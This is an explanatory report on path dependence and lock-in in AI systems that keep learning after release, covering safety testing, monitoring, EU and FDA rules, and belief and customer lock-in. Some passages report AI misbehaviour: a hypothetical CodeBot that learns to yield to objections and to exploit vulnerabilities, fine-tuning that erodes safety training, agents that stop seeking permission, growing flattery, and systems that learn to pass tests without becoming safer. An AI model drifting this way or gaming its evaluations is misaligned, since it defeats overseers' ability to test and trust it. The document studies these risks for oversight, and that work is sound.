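Only third-degree path dependence involves an avoidable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis argue that it requires unusual conditions. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gains 10 from technology A and 4 from B, although B becomes the better choice if enough people adopt it. If people know this and expect many adopters, they can choose B from the start. If nobody knows it, choosing A is unfortunate but not an avoidable error. If only a few people know, they can make money by correcting the mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate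 this with 100 firms that are expected to settle at one of two sites. Someone who owned all the land at the better site could profitably spend up to 2,090 to attract them, while the owner of the other site could spend only up to 1,450.

Liebowitz and Margolis also point to home video recorders. Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the US for nearly two years, but VHS was outselling it within months of its launch there in 1977. VHS could record for four hours, compared with two for Betamax at the time. They conclude that buyers moved to the product that suited them better. This shows that an early lead can be lost, though Betamax's lead was short and few people had yet bought a recorder.

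David replies that path dependence is a property of a process, whereas the three degrees mostly grade its results. He adds that people usually patch a bad choice before it becomes disastrous, as companies did with old software before the year 2000, and that the cost of patching counts as productive investment even when a better early choice would have avoided it. This is a good answer to the demand for a spectacular example of third-degree path dependence. But patching also makes the damage harder to measure, because someone has to estimate what would have happened if people had chosen differently.

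The degrees are still useful for judging decisions about AI systems. Consider a company whose assistant saves every report in the format that its first user happened to request. If other formats would have been just as good, this is first-degree path dependence. Suppose the company also stores summaries of emails and deletes the originals. Three years later, it finds that the summaries have mixed up different people's details, as in the severance case, and it can't recover the originals. If nobody could have foreseen this, the path dependence is second-degree. If the company's own tests had revealed the problem and it could have afforded to keep the originals, it is third-degree.

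The same design decision can therefore become an avoidable error as research accumulates. For example, a company that chooses summaries after the 2026 experiments on memory could have known about the risk.

Competition may correct such errors less reliably for AI than it did for video recorders. A buyer could easily tell whether a tape was long enough for a film. Someone whose assistant has become more agreeable over the years may be happy with it, so a rival with a franker assistant might struggle to win them over. Business customers who measure error rates would be better placed to switch.

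### Sensitivity and attractors

Developers might not be able to predict where a learning system would end up, even if they knew its update rule exactly. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two possible obstacles to prediction, both taken from the study of dynamical systems, which are systems that change over time according to a rule.

One source of path dependence is sensitivity to small differences. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference *d* between two starting states grows to roughly *d* × *e*^(*λt*), where *t* is time and *λ*, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. If the difference between two assistants doubled with each session, assistants that started one part in a million apart would be completely different after about 20 sessions. Measuring their starting states a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by only ten sessions. Weather forecasts fail at long range for this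 reason, although meteorologists know the governing equations well.

Page and David both warn against confusing this sensitivity to the starting state with path dependence. Chaos can occur in a system with no randomness, where the starting state fixes everything that follows, whereas in a path-dependent process, chance events along the way shift the odds of later ones. A chaotic system may also have the same long-run averages wherever it starts. For example, nobody can forecast the exact temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but that day will almost certainly be warmer than a day in January.

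The other obstacle is that a system can have more than one attractor. An attractor is a region of states that a system moves into and then stays in, and its basin is the set of starting points that lead there. The email assistant that follows its majority has two attractors, one where it always asks and one where it never does, and the boundary between their basins is at 50%. Assistants starting at 10%, 20% and 40% would all end up always asking, so observing them would not reveal the other attractor.

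Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest how attractors could arise at each level of learning. Within a session, a long context could hold a model in one pattern of behaviour. In a memory store, old entries affect what the system retrieves, so they could lead to more entries like themselves. When the weights change, training could settle at any of many local minima, points where every small adjustment increases the model's error. Randomness might free a system from a shallow attractor, but users could deepen the attractor by rewarding the behaviour that belongs to it.

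A system can be chaotic without having multiple attractors, and vice versa. Lorenz's equations, a simple model of moving air, are chaotic but have a single attractor. A Hopfield network, an early type of neural network that stores patterns, has many attractors but no chaos.

For current AI systems, both obstacles are conjectures. Pacchiardi and colleagues call them plausible and treat how common and severe they are as questions for experiments. Attractors matter for testing because one run can prove that a new attractor exists, but no number of runs that end in the same place can prove that there are no others. An experiment on sensitivity also needs a control, because language models choose their words partly at random, and two identical assistants can diverge even if they receive the same messages. To separate sensitivity from this randomness, researchers would have to use the same random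 numbers in both runs or compare many runs.

### The order of training

When a system's weights change, catastrophic forgetting often gives recent training data more influence than older data, unlike in the urn. Suppose a model's tendency to flatter is a single number that starts at 0 and moves 2% of the way towards each new training example. A hundred examples at +1 followed by a hundred at −1 leave it at about −0.75. The opposite order leaves it at about +0.75, and a random order leaves it near 0.

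Order matters here, but its effect fades with more training. If both models then train on the same 200 further examples, the difference between them shrinks from 1.5 to less than 0.03. In Page's terms, the number is outcome-dependent but not equilibrium-dependent. For memory stores, order mattered in the shuffling experiment with the email agent mainly for the design that arranged its summaries in a tree.

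A real network has billions of weights, and training it on one thing can change behaviour that seems unrelated. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that began talking about goblins more often after training rewarded it for a "Nerdy" personality. They also cite experiments in which training on a narrow kind of misbehaviour led to misalignment in other contexts. These cases show that training can have effects well beyond its target, but not whether those effects depend on when the training happens.

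Researchers could test whether the order of training has a lasting effect by giving identical copies of a model the same material in two different orders, repeating each order several times to see how much the results vary by chance. They could then train all the copies on the same new data. If the difference between the two groups shrinks towards zero, order had only a temporary effect. If it levels off well above zero, the effect is more lasting, although a slowly shrinking difference could look much the same for a long time.

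### Losing the ability to learn

Early training could also have a lasting effect by making a network worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier but can still learn. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues reported in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that networks trained by standard methods on a long series of tasks gradually became worse at learning new ones, until they did no better than a shallow network. Their experiments used image classification and reinforcement learning, so they don't establish whether, or how quickly, a large language model would lose plasticity.

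The one-number model of flattery shows why this could make a bad habit persist. With a step of 2%, about 35 corrective examples remove half of an unwanted tendency. If the step has fallen to 0.1%, the same reduction takes nearly 700. Someone monitoring the system might conclude that the corrections were badly chosen, when the network had become slow to learn.

Dohare and colleagues found that a network could keep its plasticity if the training algorithm continually reset a small fraction of its less-used units to random values. Developers who start again from a newly trained base model would also avoid the loss of plasticity built up in the old one. An assistant that learns only through a memory store can't lose plasticity in this way, because its weights never change.

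## Testing and regulating a system that changes after release

A safety test examines a system in one state. If the system learns from use, the result may not hold for other copies of the product, or for the same copy a month later.

Suppose a test measures how often a system answers a fixed set of questions unsafely. For a system in state *z*, the result is

*r*(*z*) = average, over the test questions *x*, of the chance of an unsafe answer to *x* in state *z*.

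A frozen model has one value of *r*, but a product that keeps a separate memory for each of its million users has a million values, and any of them can change after each session.

### A million states to test

Suppose a company releases one model to a million users, each with a separate memory store, and a full set of safety tests takes a day for each user's version of the system. One test machine would need about 2,700 years to test every version once. A thousand machines would need 1,000 days, by which time the first results would be almost three years old. A million machines could finish in a day, but people would keep using their assistants during the tests, so the results would describe the memories as they were a day earlier.

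Testing a random sample helps only with common faults. As with a track record of 3,000 tasks, finding no case of a particular fault in 3,000 assistants suggests only that fewer than one in 1,000 has it, which could still mean almost 1,000 faulty assistants among the million. To have the same confidence that fewer than ten are faulty, the company would have to test 300,000, and the result would again go out of date as the memories changed.

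Frequent updates make it difficult to test every version, even with few systems. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk given in 2025 and again in February 2026, Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model that updates every minute. Together, those models would go through 720,000 versions a day. Cursor, by contrast, can test each new version of Composer because its users share one set of weights and new versions are hours apart.

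### How a passed test expires

In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a post for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez describes how a test result could go out of date. His hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, it refuses to write malware and has only a limited ability to exploit known vulnerabilities. Over six months of work with security researchers, who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons, it becomes better at exploiting them.

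CodeBot also learns that people who object to a refusal usually have a good reason. Suppose 95 out of 100 do. If CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it will tend to give in to anyone who objects, including the five without a good reason. The original tests then no longer show how it handles dangerous requests, even though nobody has attacked it.

Barez limits this argument to changes in weights, because they are harder to reverse than changes to a memory store. But test results can also become outdated when the weights stay the same, as when Shao and colleagues' coding agent became much less likely to refuse malicious requests.

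A model that learns continually also keeps changing after its safety training. Later learning changes the same weights, and as Barez notes, nothing protects the ones that make the model safe.

There is some evidence that later training can undo safety training. Chan cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets made models less safe. She also describes how someone turned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b back into something like a base model by training it on a small collection of web text. Both cases involved deliberate training, so they show that safety training is fragile but not how quickly ordinary use would weaken it.

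Chan says repeating the safety training after every update would be far too expensive with current methods. Giving agents whose weights change a little character training every day, as has been suggested, would therefore require a much cheaper method. Chan thinks solving catastrophic forgetting in the right way might avoid the problem, since a model that kept its old knowledge could keep its old values too. She asks whether developers could give a model core beliefs that change less easily than its beliefs about particular facts. But she cites evidence that skills in a network depend on one another and are hard to isolate. A protected core would also preserve any mistaken values it contained.

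A system that is tested often may learn from the tests how to pass them without becoming safer. Developers can avoid this by switching off learning during a test, or by testing a copy and then discarding it. Even then, if they keep choosing the updates that score best on the same tests, they will gradually select for systems that do well on those tests in particular.

### Simulated histories and forecasts

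Since nobody can test every state, Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to run many copies of a system through long simulated histories before release to find out what behaviour can develop. They would then use the results to forecast how copies in real use are likely to change.

The simulations would run in a sandbox, a controlled test environment. Evaluators could write the inputs, including attacks, use simulated users who react to the system's outputs, or let the system choose its own next task. The system would learn from feedback as it ran, and evaluators would pause its learning at regular intervals to test its capabilities and propensities. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) recommends a similar approach for robots, which can influence what they learn by choosing what to attempt. The simulated histories would include changes to the robot's body.

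Evaluators could test an email assistant by running 1,000 copies through five simulated years, giving each copy a different imaginary owner and testing it once a quarter. If each test took a day, 1,000 machines could finish the 20 tests per copy in 20 days, plus the time needed to run the simulations. If 30 copies stopped asking before they sent emails, the evaluators could look for what those copies had in common, such as an early note that the owner disliked interruptions.

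These histories would also provide training data for a predictive monitor. Each example would include a copy's state, its next interactions, and the behaviour that evaluators measured some time later. Once deployed, the monitor might estimate the chance that a particular assistant will stop asking within three months. Its estimates would have to be calibrated, so that about 20% of the assistants given a 20% chance did stop asking. It should also warn when an assistant is becoming harder to predict or when its inputs look like an attack.

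Two further measures would use these forecasts. Gated adaptation prevents a system from accumulating more experience than the forecasts cover. If the forecasts were reliable for three months, the assistant would stop learning after three months until someone tested it again. A circuit breaker pauses learning, or restores an earlier state, when a monitor detects that the system is becoming unpredictable or moving towards behaviour that nobody has studied.

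Barez suggests a similar limit, which would require retesting a model whenever it moved too far from the version that evaluators examined. If a model gives unsafe answers 1% of the time in a test, the company tolerates 5%, and no session can add more than 0.1 percentage points, the test result remains useful for 40 sessions. But nobody knows the largest change a session can cause in a language model. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent seemed safe for 60 rounds before its behaviour collapsed, so a limit based on its average rate of change over those rounds would have been falsely reassuring.

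Forecasts could also fail if tiny differences between assistants grow quickly, or if some assistants reach attractors that never appeared in the sandbox. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest designing systems to avoid these problems, for example with contractive update rules, which bring different states closer together when they receive the same inputs. If each update reduces the difference between two assistants by 10%, only about 12% of it remains after 20 updates. Contraction makes their behaviour easier to predict, but it would also reduce useful differences, such as what each assistant has learned about its owner.

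### What researchers have built

Researchers have built several parts of this scheme, mostly for narrow settings. The email experiment by Al-Tawaha and colleagues is close to a trajectory test, but the agent's replies couldn't influence its later inputs.

*ContextEcho* (2026) measures how a coding agent's persona changes during a long session. It copies the session at a chosen step, questions the copy and then discards it, so the test doesn't affect the agent's work. A control replaces the real history with meaningless text of the same length and structure, which helps separate the effect of the history's content from the effect of a long context.

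*ContinualDrive* (2026) tests a series of weight updates to a system that plans a self-driving car's movements. It compares the updated versions with the starting version, a comparison that Drexler's fleet would need to catch gradual drift. It also counts the cases that get worse and reports the worst stage in the series. Repeating the training with different random numbers helps separate the effect of the order of updates from chance.

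The closest thing to a predictive monitor that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite is a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues, which predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in its context. The model covers a single session. Forecasting an assistant's behaviour over years of use with a person who also changes is much harder.

Checking individual updates is closer to ordinary engineering. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends that robot developers identify what a robot does badly, collect experience of those situations, update a copy offline, and release the copy only if it passes tests of its safety and its new and existing skills. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) points out that a check that rejects every update blocks every harmful one but also prevents the system from improving. Researchers should therefore count the useful updates that a check rejects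 as well as the harmful ones it accepts. In the paper's experiments, each decision about an update uses fresh test environments, and the results of a wider audit stay hidden from the learning process. This makes it harder to select updates that merely suit a familiar test.

Some researchers think that preventing learning is more dangerous than allowing it. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual reinforcement learning, argues that a fixed system either gets worse as the world changes or needs human intervention, which carries its own risks. This fairly describes the hospital's model after the scanners change. But the hospital could also use a new version that the developer had trained and tested offline, so constant learning and no learning aren't the only options.

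Pacchiardi and colleagues also answer several objections to their proposal. They accept the objection that users can already build agents from a model in ways its developer never tested, and regard trajectory testing as part of the solution. Some people think that no general-purpose learning system can avoid sensitivity and multiple attractors. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that researchers can start to find out whether this is true by testing the systems people already use. They acknowledge that nothing obliges developers to adopt designs that are easier to test, and leave regulation to later work.

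### Rules for finished models

*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) examines how continual learning would affect regulation. Some rules in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, a rough measure of what a model can do. This measure would become less reliable if a model below the threshold could gain dangerous abilities from its users. An audit before release would also miss abilities that a model later learned at a pharmaceutical company or in a university laboratory.

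Liability would also become harder to assign. In one example, a developer takes effective steps to prevent its model from discriminating by race. Another company adapts the model for insurance, and an insurance agent's everyday use unintentionally makes it discriminate. The agent caused the change but may know little about AI. The developer understands the risk better but no longer controls what the model learns.

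Many people have proposed regulating AI companies' general practices instead of individual models. Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning could weaken this approach too, because important changes would happen after the model left its developer. Regulators could inspect individual copies, but continuous monitoring would raise privacy concerns. They could also restrict how developers let their models change. He stresses that this is speculative because no company has released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, and that such learning may turn out to be harmless.

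### The EU's exemption for planned changes

The EU's AI Act already has rules for systems that keep learning, but they apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those for screening job applicants and some medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to maintain suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Its fourth paragraph requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that a learning system's biased outputs will influence its later inputs.

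A hiring system could create such a loop if it ranked applicants, the employer interviewed only those near the top, and the developer retrained the system on the people who got jobs. The rule clearly applies to cases like this, but "as far as possible" is not a measurable limit. In its non-binding robustness guide, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, refers to a European technical standard on accuracy and robustness that is still being developed.

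Under *Article 43* of the EU AI Act, a substantial modification to a system normally triggers a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. If a system keeps learning after release, however, changes don't count as substantial when the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, adds that the original assessment must have covered those changes.

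It is unclear how specific the plan must be. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European policy research centre, gives the example of an employer that regularly retrains a hiring system on the last twelve months of applications. Retraining could make the system slightly more accurate for some demographic groups and less accurate for others. Whether that change is substantial depends partly on what the original assessment anticipated, so providers have a reason to define the assessment's scope broadly. Providers of hiring systems carry out this assessment themselves, without an outside body, so they can both write and approve the list of permitted changes.

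Most of the persistent assistants in use today probably fall outside these rules. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare later versions against. A company that uses one to build a recruiting tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The position is less clear when human resources staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs, and even less clear when an agent starts doing high-risk work that nobody specifically assigned to it.

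The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, also delays the high-risk duties. The section that contains Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay doesn't explicitly cover the section that contains Article 43, on conformity assessments, but these assessments have little to check until the main requirements apply.

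Systems on the market before those dates come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether years of learning would count as such a change. If not, a private company's hiring system released in early 2027 could keep learning for a long time without having to meet the new requirements.

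### The FDA's approach

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already authorises some changes to medical AI in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on their use for AI two years later.

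A plan for the hospital's scan-reading model might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require the new version to detect at least 95% of tumours in a separate set of scans, with no more false alarms than before. If the new version failed, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. Using the model for a different disease would normally require a new submission.

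This is a useful precedent for periodic retraining, because the manufacturer has a definite version to test each time. It is less useful for personal assistants. The FDA advises manufacturers to include in a plan a limited number of specific changes that they can verify, whereas "the assistant will learn its owner's preferences" is open-ended. A plan could still set limits on the result, such as never sending money without permission, but the company would need a way to check that every user's assistant stays within them.

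Approving each system's changes separately can also miss problems that arise between systems. CERRE describes a hospital in which one system estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to two others, one that advises on anaesthesia and one that decides how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. An update makes the risk scores more accurate for elderly patients and complies with a change control plan. But the other two systems were tested with the old scores, so the alarm system may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it.

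### Whether monitoring is enough

Companies already monitor their products after release and can respond to problems as they appear, so forecasting every change may seem unnecessary. Recital 155 of the AI Act describes monitoring after release as a key way to address risks from systems that keep learning. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) also suggests monitoring as a possible safeguard, but adds that much depends on how continual learning works in practice.

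Monitoring has already helped detect and correct some faults, such as the sycophancy of an OpenAI update and Composer's needless questions. In both cases, users shared one model, so the fault appeared in many conversations at once and the company could correct it for everyone.

Separate memories make faults much harder to see in overall figures. Suppose assistants normally make a serious mistake in 1% of tasks, but one in 1,000 develops a fault that raises its rate to 20%. The average across all users rises only to about 1.02%. A company could find the faulty assistants by checking each user's results, but software or staff would have to examine a great many private conversations. The checks would also miss changes that users like, such as growing flattery.

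Monitors can become outdated too. Developers usually tune them to the behaviour of the released version, so Pacchiardi and colleagues expect them to raise false alarms about things the system has since learned to do well, and to miss new kinds of failure. Chan suggests checking for consistency, which doesn't require a fixed list of correct answers. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws equally well by day and by night, even if those laws change. Such a test can keep working as the system learns, but a car that breaks the law equally often by day and by night would pass it.

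Ordinary monitoring is most likely to be enough when users share the same model, failures show up quickly, and the company can reverse them before they do much harm. An assistant that changes slowly in private meets none of these conditions well, and its owner may already depend on it by the time anyone notices.

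## Lock-in of beliefs, customers and institutions

A state is locked in when leaving it has become very difficult, very expensive or impossible, even though a better one is available. Complete lock-in is rare, so it helps to treat lock-in as a matter of degree, which depends on how the difficulty and expense of leaving compare with the benefit, and on how long the state lasts. A two-year phone contract with a large cancellation fee is expensive to leave, but it ends on a known date. Someone who has bought the same brand of notebook for forty years could switch tomorrow at no cost, so a very old habit may involve no lock-in.

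People sometimes create lock-in on purpose. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would abandon its protection of human dignity, so that no later majority can remove that protection. Lock-in is harmful when what persists is mistaken or cruel, or when the people who suffer from it cannot end it.

### Beliefs that circulate through a model

An assistant that learns from its users can repeat their opinions back to them. If they take its answer as independent confirmation, they become more confident, and the next version learns from those more confident opinions. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that new evidence does little to change.

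Their mathematical model has one assistant and *N* − 1 people trying to estimate an unknown number, such as the average temperature of a lake. Each round, every person takes an imprecise measurement and sees the assistant's estimate, which combines everybody's current beliefs. The assistant weights each person's belief by *λ*₁, and each person weights the assistant's estimate by *λ*₂. At a weight of 1, the other side's stated confidence counts in full, and at 0.1 it counts a tenth as much.

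The people don't realise that the assistant's estimate already includes their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The assistant then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it on to everyone else. Each time a piece of evidence travels from the people to the assistant and back, the weight of this echo changes by a factor of

(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂.

If the factor is below 1, the echoes fade and the group converges on the truth. If it is above 1, they grow until the earliest measurements outweigh all later ones. With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, the factor is 1.21, and after 50 round trips an echo has nearly 14,000 times its original weight. With both weights at 0.09, an echo has almost disappeared by then.

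Qiu and colleagues prove that above this threshold, the group has no chance of converging on the exact truth. Any other final estimate counts as false, however close it is, so a group that settles on 15.1 degrees when the lake is at 15 has locked in a false belief. The theorem doesn't establish how large the error will be.

The threshold also depends on how the assistant combines people's beliefs. If it adds up their confidence, a million users can push the factor above 1 even when they trust the assistant very little. If it averages their confidence, *λ*₁ is 1/(*N* − 1) and the factor is *λ*₂, so lock-in requires people to trust the assistant more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger. They leave open how the loop interacts with fact-checking and with abilities a model gains from sources other than its users.

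A second test used opinions instead of numbers. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with views taken from Reddit debates. One debate was about whether people would remember Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a US Supreme Court judge, as having failed her own ideals by not stepping down when she was ill. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising their own opinions, and then revised their views. In the Ginsburg debate, the group began split into two camps, but after 200 rounds nearly everyone was close to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Opinions on the other three topics also gathered near one end of the scale.

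Averaging a divided group should produce a moderate view, so double counting alone probably doesn't explain why the group became extreme. The way GPT-4.1 Nano summarises and rewrites opinions may have contributed. The researchers also told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence about the topic. A real population would have many other sources of information and vary much more than 100 copies of one model.

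### What the ChatGPT records can show about cause

Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the ideas in people's messages and arranged them in a tree, with related ideas on nearby branches. They used the tree to score the diversity of a set of messages from 0 (every idea is the same) to 1 (no ideas are related). Their main analysis used the 2.5% of ideas most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

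If the loop narrows people's thinking, diversity should fall over time. It fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also checked whether the trend changed when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most influences on users change gradually, so a sharp bend on that date suggests that the switch contributed to it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches for which they had data.

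They also followed the most active 1% of users individually, to check that the bends did not come from a change in who was using the site. All six measures of diversity pointed downwards after a switch, but only two were statistically significant. The main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

Even if the switches caused the bends, the loop may not be the reason. A new version may write in a different style, refuse different requests or be better at certain tasks, and any of these could change what people ask about. The analysis can't separate such changes from the effect of training on users' opinions. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't yet certain why diversity dropped and describe the evidence as preliminary.

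The records also show what people wrote about, not what they believed. Someone could write about a single moral question for a month and change their mind about it twice. A fall in diversity also doesn't by itself establish lock-in, because the data don't show how hard it would be to reverse.

An experiment could answer more of these questions. A company could randomly assign people to two models that differed only in whether their training included recent conversations with users. After some months, it could show both groups good evidence against a belief they held and see which group was slower to change its mind. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could run randomised trials with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

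Research on whether recommender systems enclose people in echo chambers suggests that a clear answer may take time. Some randomised trials have found that they do, other studies have found the opposite, and reviews have reached no firm conclusion. Recommender systems adapt to each person, whereas a model shared by everyone could make a whole population more alike. Qiu and colleagues argue that giving each user a separate memory would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. In their mathematical model, even a single person and an assistant can lock in a false belief if the trust between them is high enough.

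### When data give a company a lasting advantage

Data from users can also make it harder for customers to leave a company. If a product improves as people use it, the improvement attracts more users, who supply more data. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, distinguish across-user learning from within-user learning. In across-user learning, each customer's data improve the product for everyone, as when Google Maps uses drivers' movements to predict traffic. In within-user learning, a customer's data improve the product only for that customer, as when a smart thermostat learns when its owner likes the house warm.

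Their model has two companies that compete on price. The value of each product is its basic quality plus an amount that grows with past sales, up to a ceiling. With across-user learning, a company that wins the market once keeps winning because its lead grows. This is a form of increasing returns, but in the basic model it doesn't leave customers with the wrong product. Both companies cut their prices to attract customers and their data, and the one that can create more value in the long run can afford to cut further. A newcomer with little data but a better learning method can therefore defeat an established rival.

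Within-user learning gives the company no advantage with new customers, but existing customers lose more by leaving the longer they stay. When a product also learns across users, people have a reason to choose whichever product they expect others to choose, even if every product is free. An inferior product could then win because people expect others to choose it.

Hagiu and Wright explain in *Is knowledge power?* why many companies gain less from their data than they hope. A smart thermostat learns its owner's habits quickly, so Nest, which made the first one, soon had serious competitors. Speech-recognition software used to need training on each owner's voice, until researchers used existing databases to build systems that could understand almost anyone. Data are more likely to protect a company from competitors when rare cases matter. A self-driving car that copes with 99% of situations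 still isn't safe enough, so extra miles of driving data that cover rare conditions such as dust storms remain valuable.

Large language models probably gain less from their users than search engines do. According to a summary by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, one reason is that conversations are complex, which makes it hard for companies to use them to improve their models steadily. Cursor's five-hour cycle shows that a company can do this when users' reactions are easy to interpret, as they often are in programming. In another article, Hagiu and Wright conclude that network effects based on data are usually weaker than ordinary ones, such as those of a telephone network, and less likely to cause lock-in.

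A personal memory may hold customers more firmly, because a rival can't buy it or collect it from anyone else. Like the thermostat's knowledge, part of it takes little time to build. An assistant needs only a few weeks to learn that its owner is a vegetarian who likes short answers, but its records of her projects, clients and past decisions can keep growing in value for years. She may never have decided to build up these records. Ireri points out that when OpenAI extended memory to free users, it was on by default except in the EU.

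### The price of starting again

Suppose a consultant's assistant saves her time by remembering her clients. Each month of use adds ten minutes to the memory's monthly saving, which levels off at two hours a month after a year. A rival assistant then becomes available. It would save her an extra hour every month but would start with an empty memory.

If she switches, she loses two hours and gains one in the first month. The new memory then improves by ten minutes a month. She is worse off for six months, breaks even in the seventh, and has made up her losses only by the end of the thirteenth. Without the rival's extra hour, the missing memory would cost her

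120 + 110 + … + 10 = 780 minutes,

or 13 hours in total. If the old memory had kept improving at the same rate for three years before levelling off, the cost would be 111 hours.

If the new assistant started with even half of the old one's memory, she would lose three and a half hours by switching, instead of 13. The new assistant would match her old one in the first month and do better from the second.

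AI companies have begun to offer such transfers. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes two methods. Users can copy a prompt from Gemini, paste it into the old assistant and copy the reply back, or they can upload a file of past chats, which both ChatGPT and Claude let people download. In spring 2026, neither method was available to people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, or to anyone using a work or school account. Google says it uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training models on them.

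Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* offers a similar copy-and-paste import. Anthropic tells potential customers there, "You've spent months teaching another AI how you work", which fairly describes what makes switching hard. Even within its own product, Anthropic does not let people load data exported from one personal Claude account into another.

In TechRadar's *'Sum up what you know about me'*, a reviewer who moved from ChatGPT to Gemini called the copied summary of preferences, habits and personal details "almost worryingly thorough". But even a thorough summary may leave out what made the old assistant useful. The old assistant selects what to include, and it could merge separate facts into a misleading rule, as happened with the two severance payments. Uploading the full chat history preserves the original wording, but the new assistant then has to identify what matters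 in it.

Memory import reduces customer lock-in, but it can also preserve mistakes. If the old assistant has wrongly concluded that the consultant wants to work less, she may transfer that conclusion to its competitor without noticing.

Copying text is also not enough to replace an agent connected to email, calendars and company software, because someone has to set up the connections and permissions again. To replace an assistant that has learned through changes to its weights, a company would need those weights or the data used to train them.

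### Why a new leader doesn't mean that users move

In 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that developers often overtake one another. GPT-4 led Epoch's capabilities index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks, for 352 days until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then to June 2026, 17 models led the index, starting with Claude 3 Opus. They stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks and a maximum of 98 days.

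The count treats any increase in the score as a change of leader, including some within the margin of error. Epoch AI notes that several leads would last moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted. Even so, the pattern is good evidence that having the most users has not given any company a permanent technical lead.

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports something similar for prices. The number of developers offering the best performance at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

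Neither set of figures shows whether customers switched companies. For example, OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini at the top, and its GPT-5 replaced its o3-pro, so an OpenAI customer could have moved to the new leader without changing company. The OECD notes that market share data are hard to obtain. Its list of risks for AI applications includes user lock-in, default settings and the bundling of AI with products people already use.

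Frequent changes in which developer has the best model could even discourage people from switching. The consultant needs 13 months to make up for what she loses by switching. If she expects her current developer to catch up with the rival within two months, she is better off staying. A business that chooses an assistant for thousands of employees could reason the same way. Developers can therefore compete fiercely over models while most of their existing customers stay.

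To measure this kind of lock-in, researchers would need records of how many regular users of one assistant mainly used another six months later. They could check whether users were less likely to leave when their assistant had stored more about them, but that alone wouldn't show that memory kept them there. People who like an assistant use it more, so it stores more about them, and they would be likely to stay anyway. Some may also stay because they are attached to a particular model. A better test would offer a random selection of users a way to import their stored memory into another assistant, then check whether they left at a higher rate than users who weren't offered it.

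### Institutions that keep their goals

Old data can keep an institution applying old rules. Imagine a benefits office whose assistant recommends decisions based on 20 years of past cases, all weighted equally. Parliament then changes the law. If the number of cases stays the same each year, decisions under the new law will make up less than 5% of the record after one year and won't reach half of it for 20 years. The assistant could go on recommending the old policy long after voters had rejected it. But this lock-in is easy to reverse, because the office could delete or relabel the old cases once somebody noticed.

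*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the far stronger claim that, with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. AGI here means AI that can do almost any job at least as well as people can. The report argues that this would be technically possible, but says much less about how likely anyone is to try it.

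Human institutions change partly because rulers die, officials disobey, and later generations reinterpret what the founders wrote. One argument for the risk of lock-in is that AGI could remove these sources of change.

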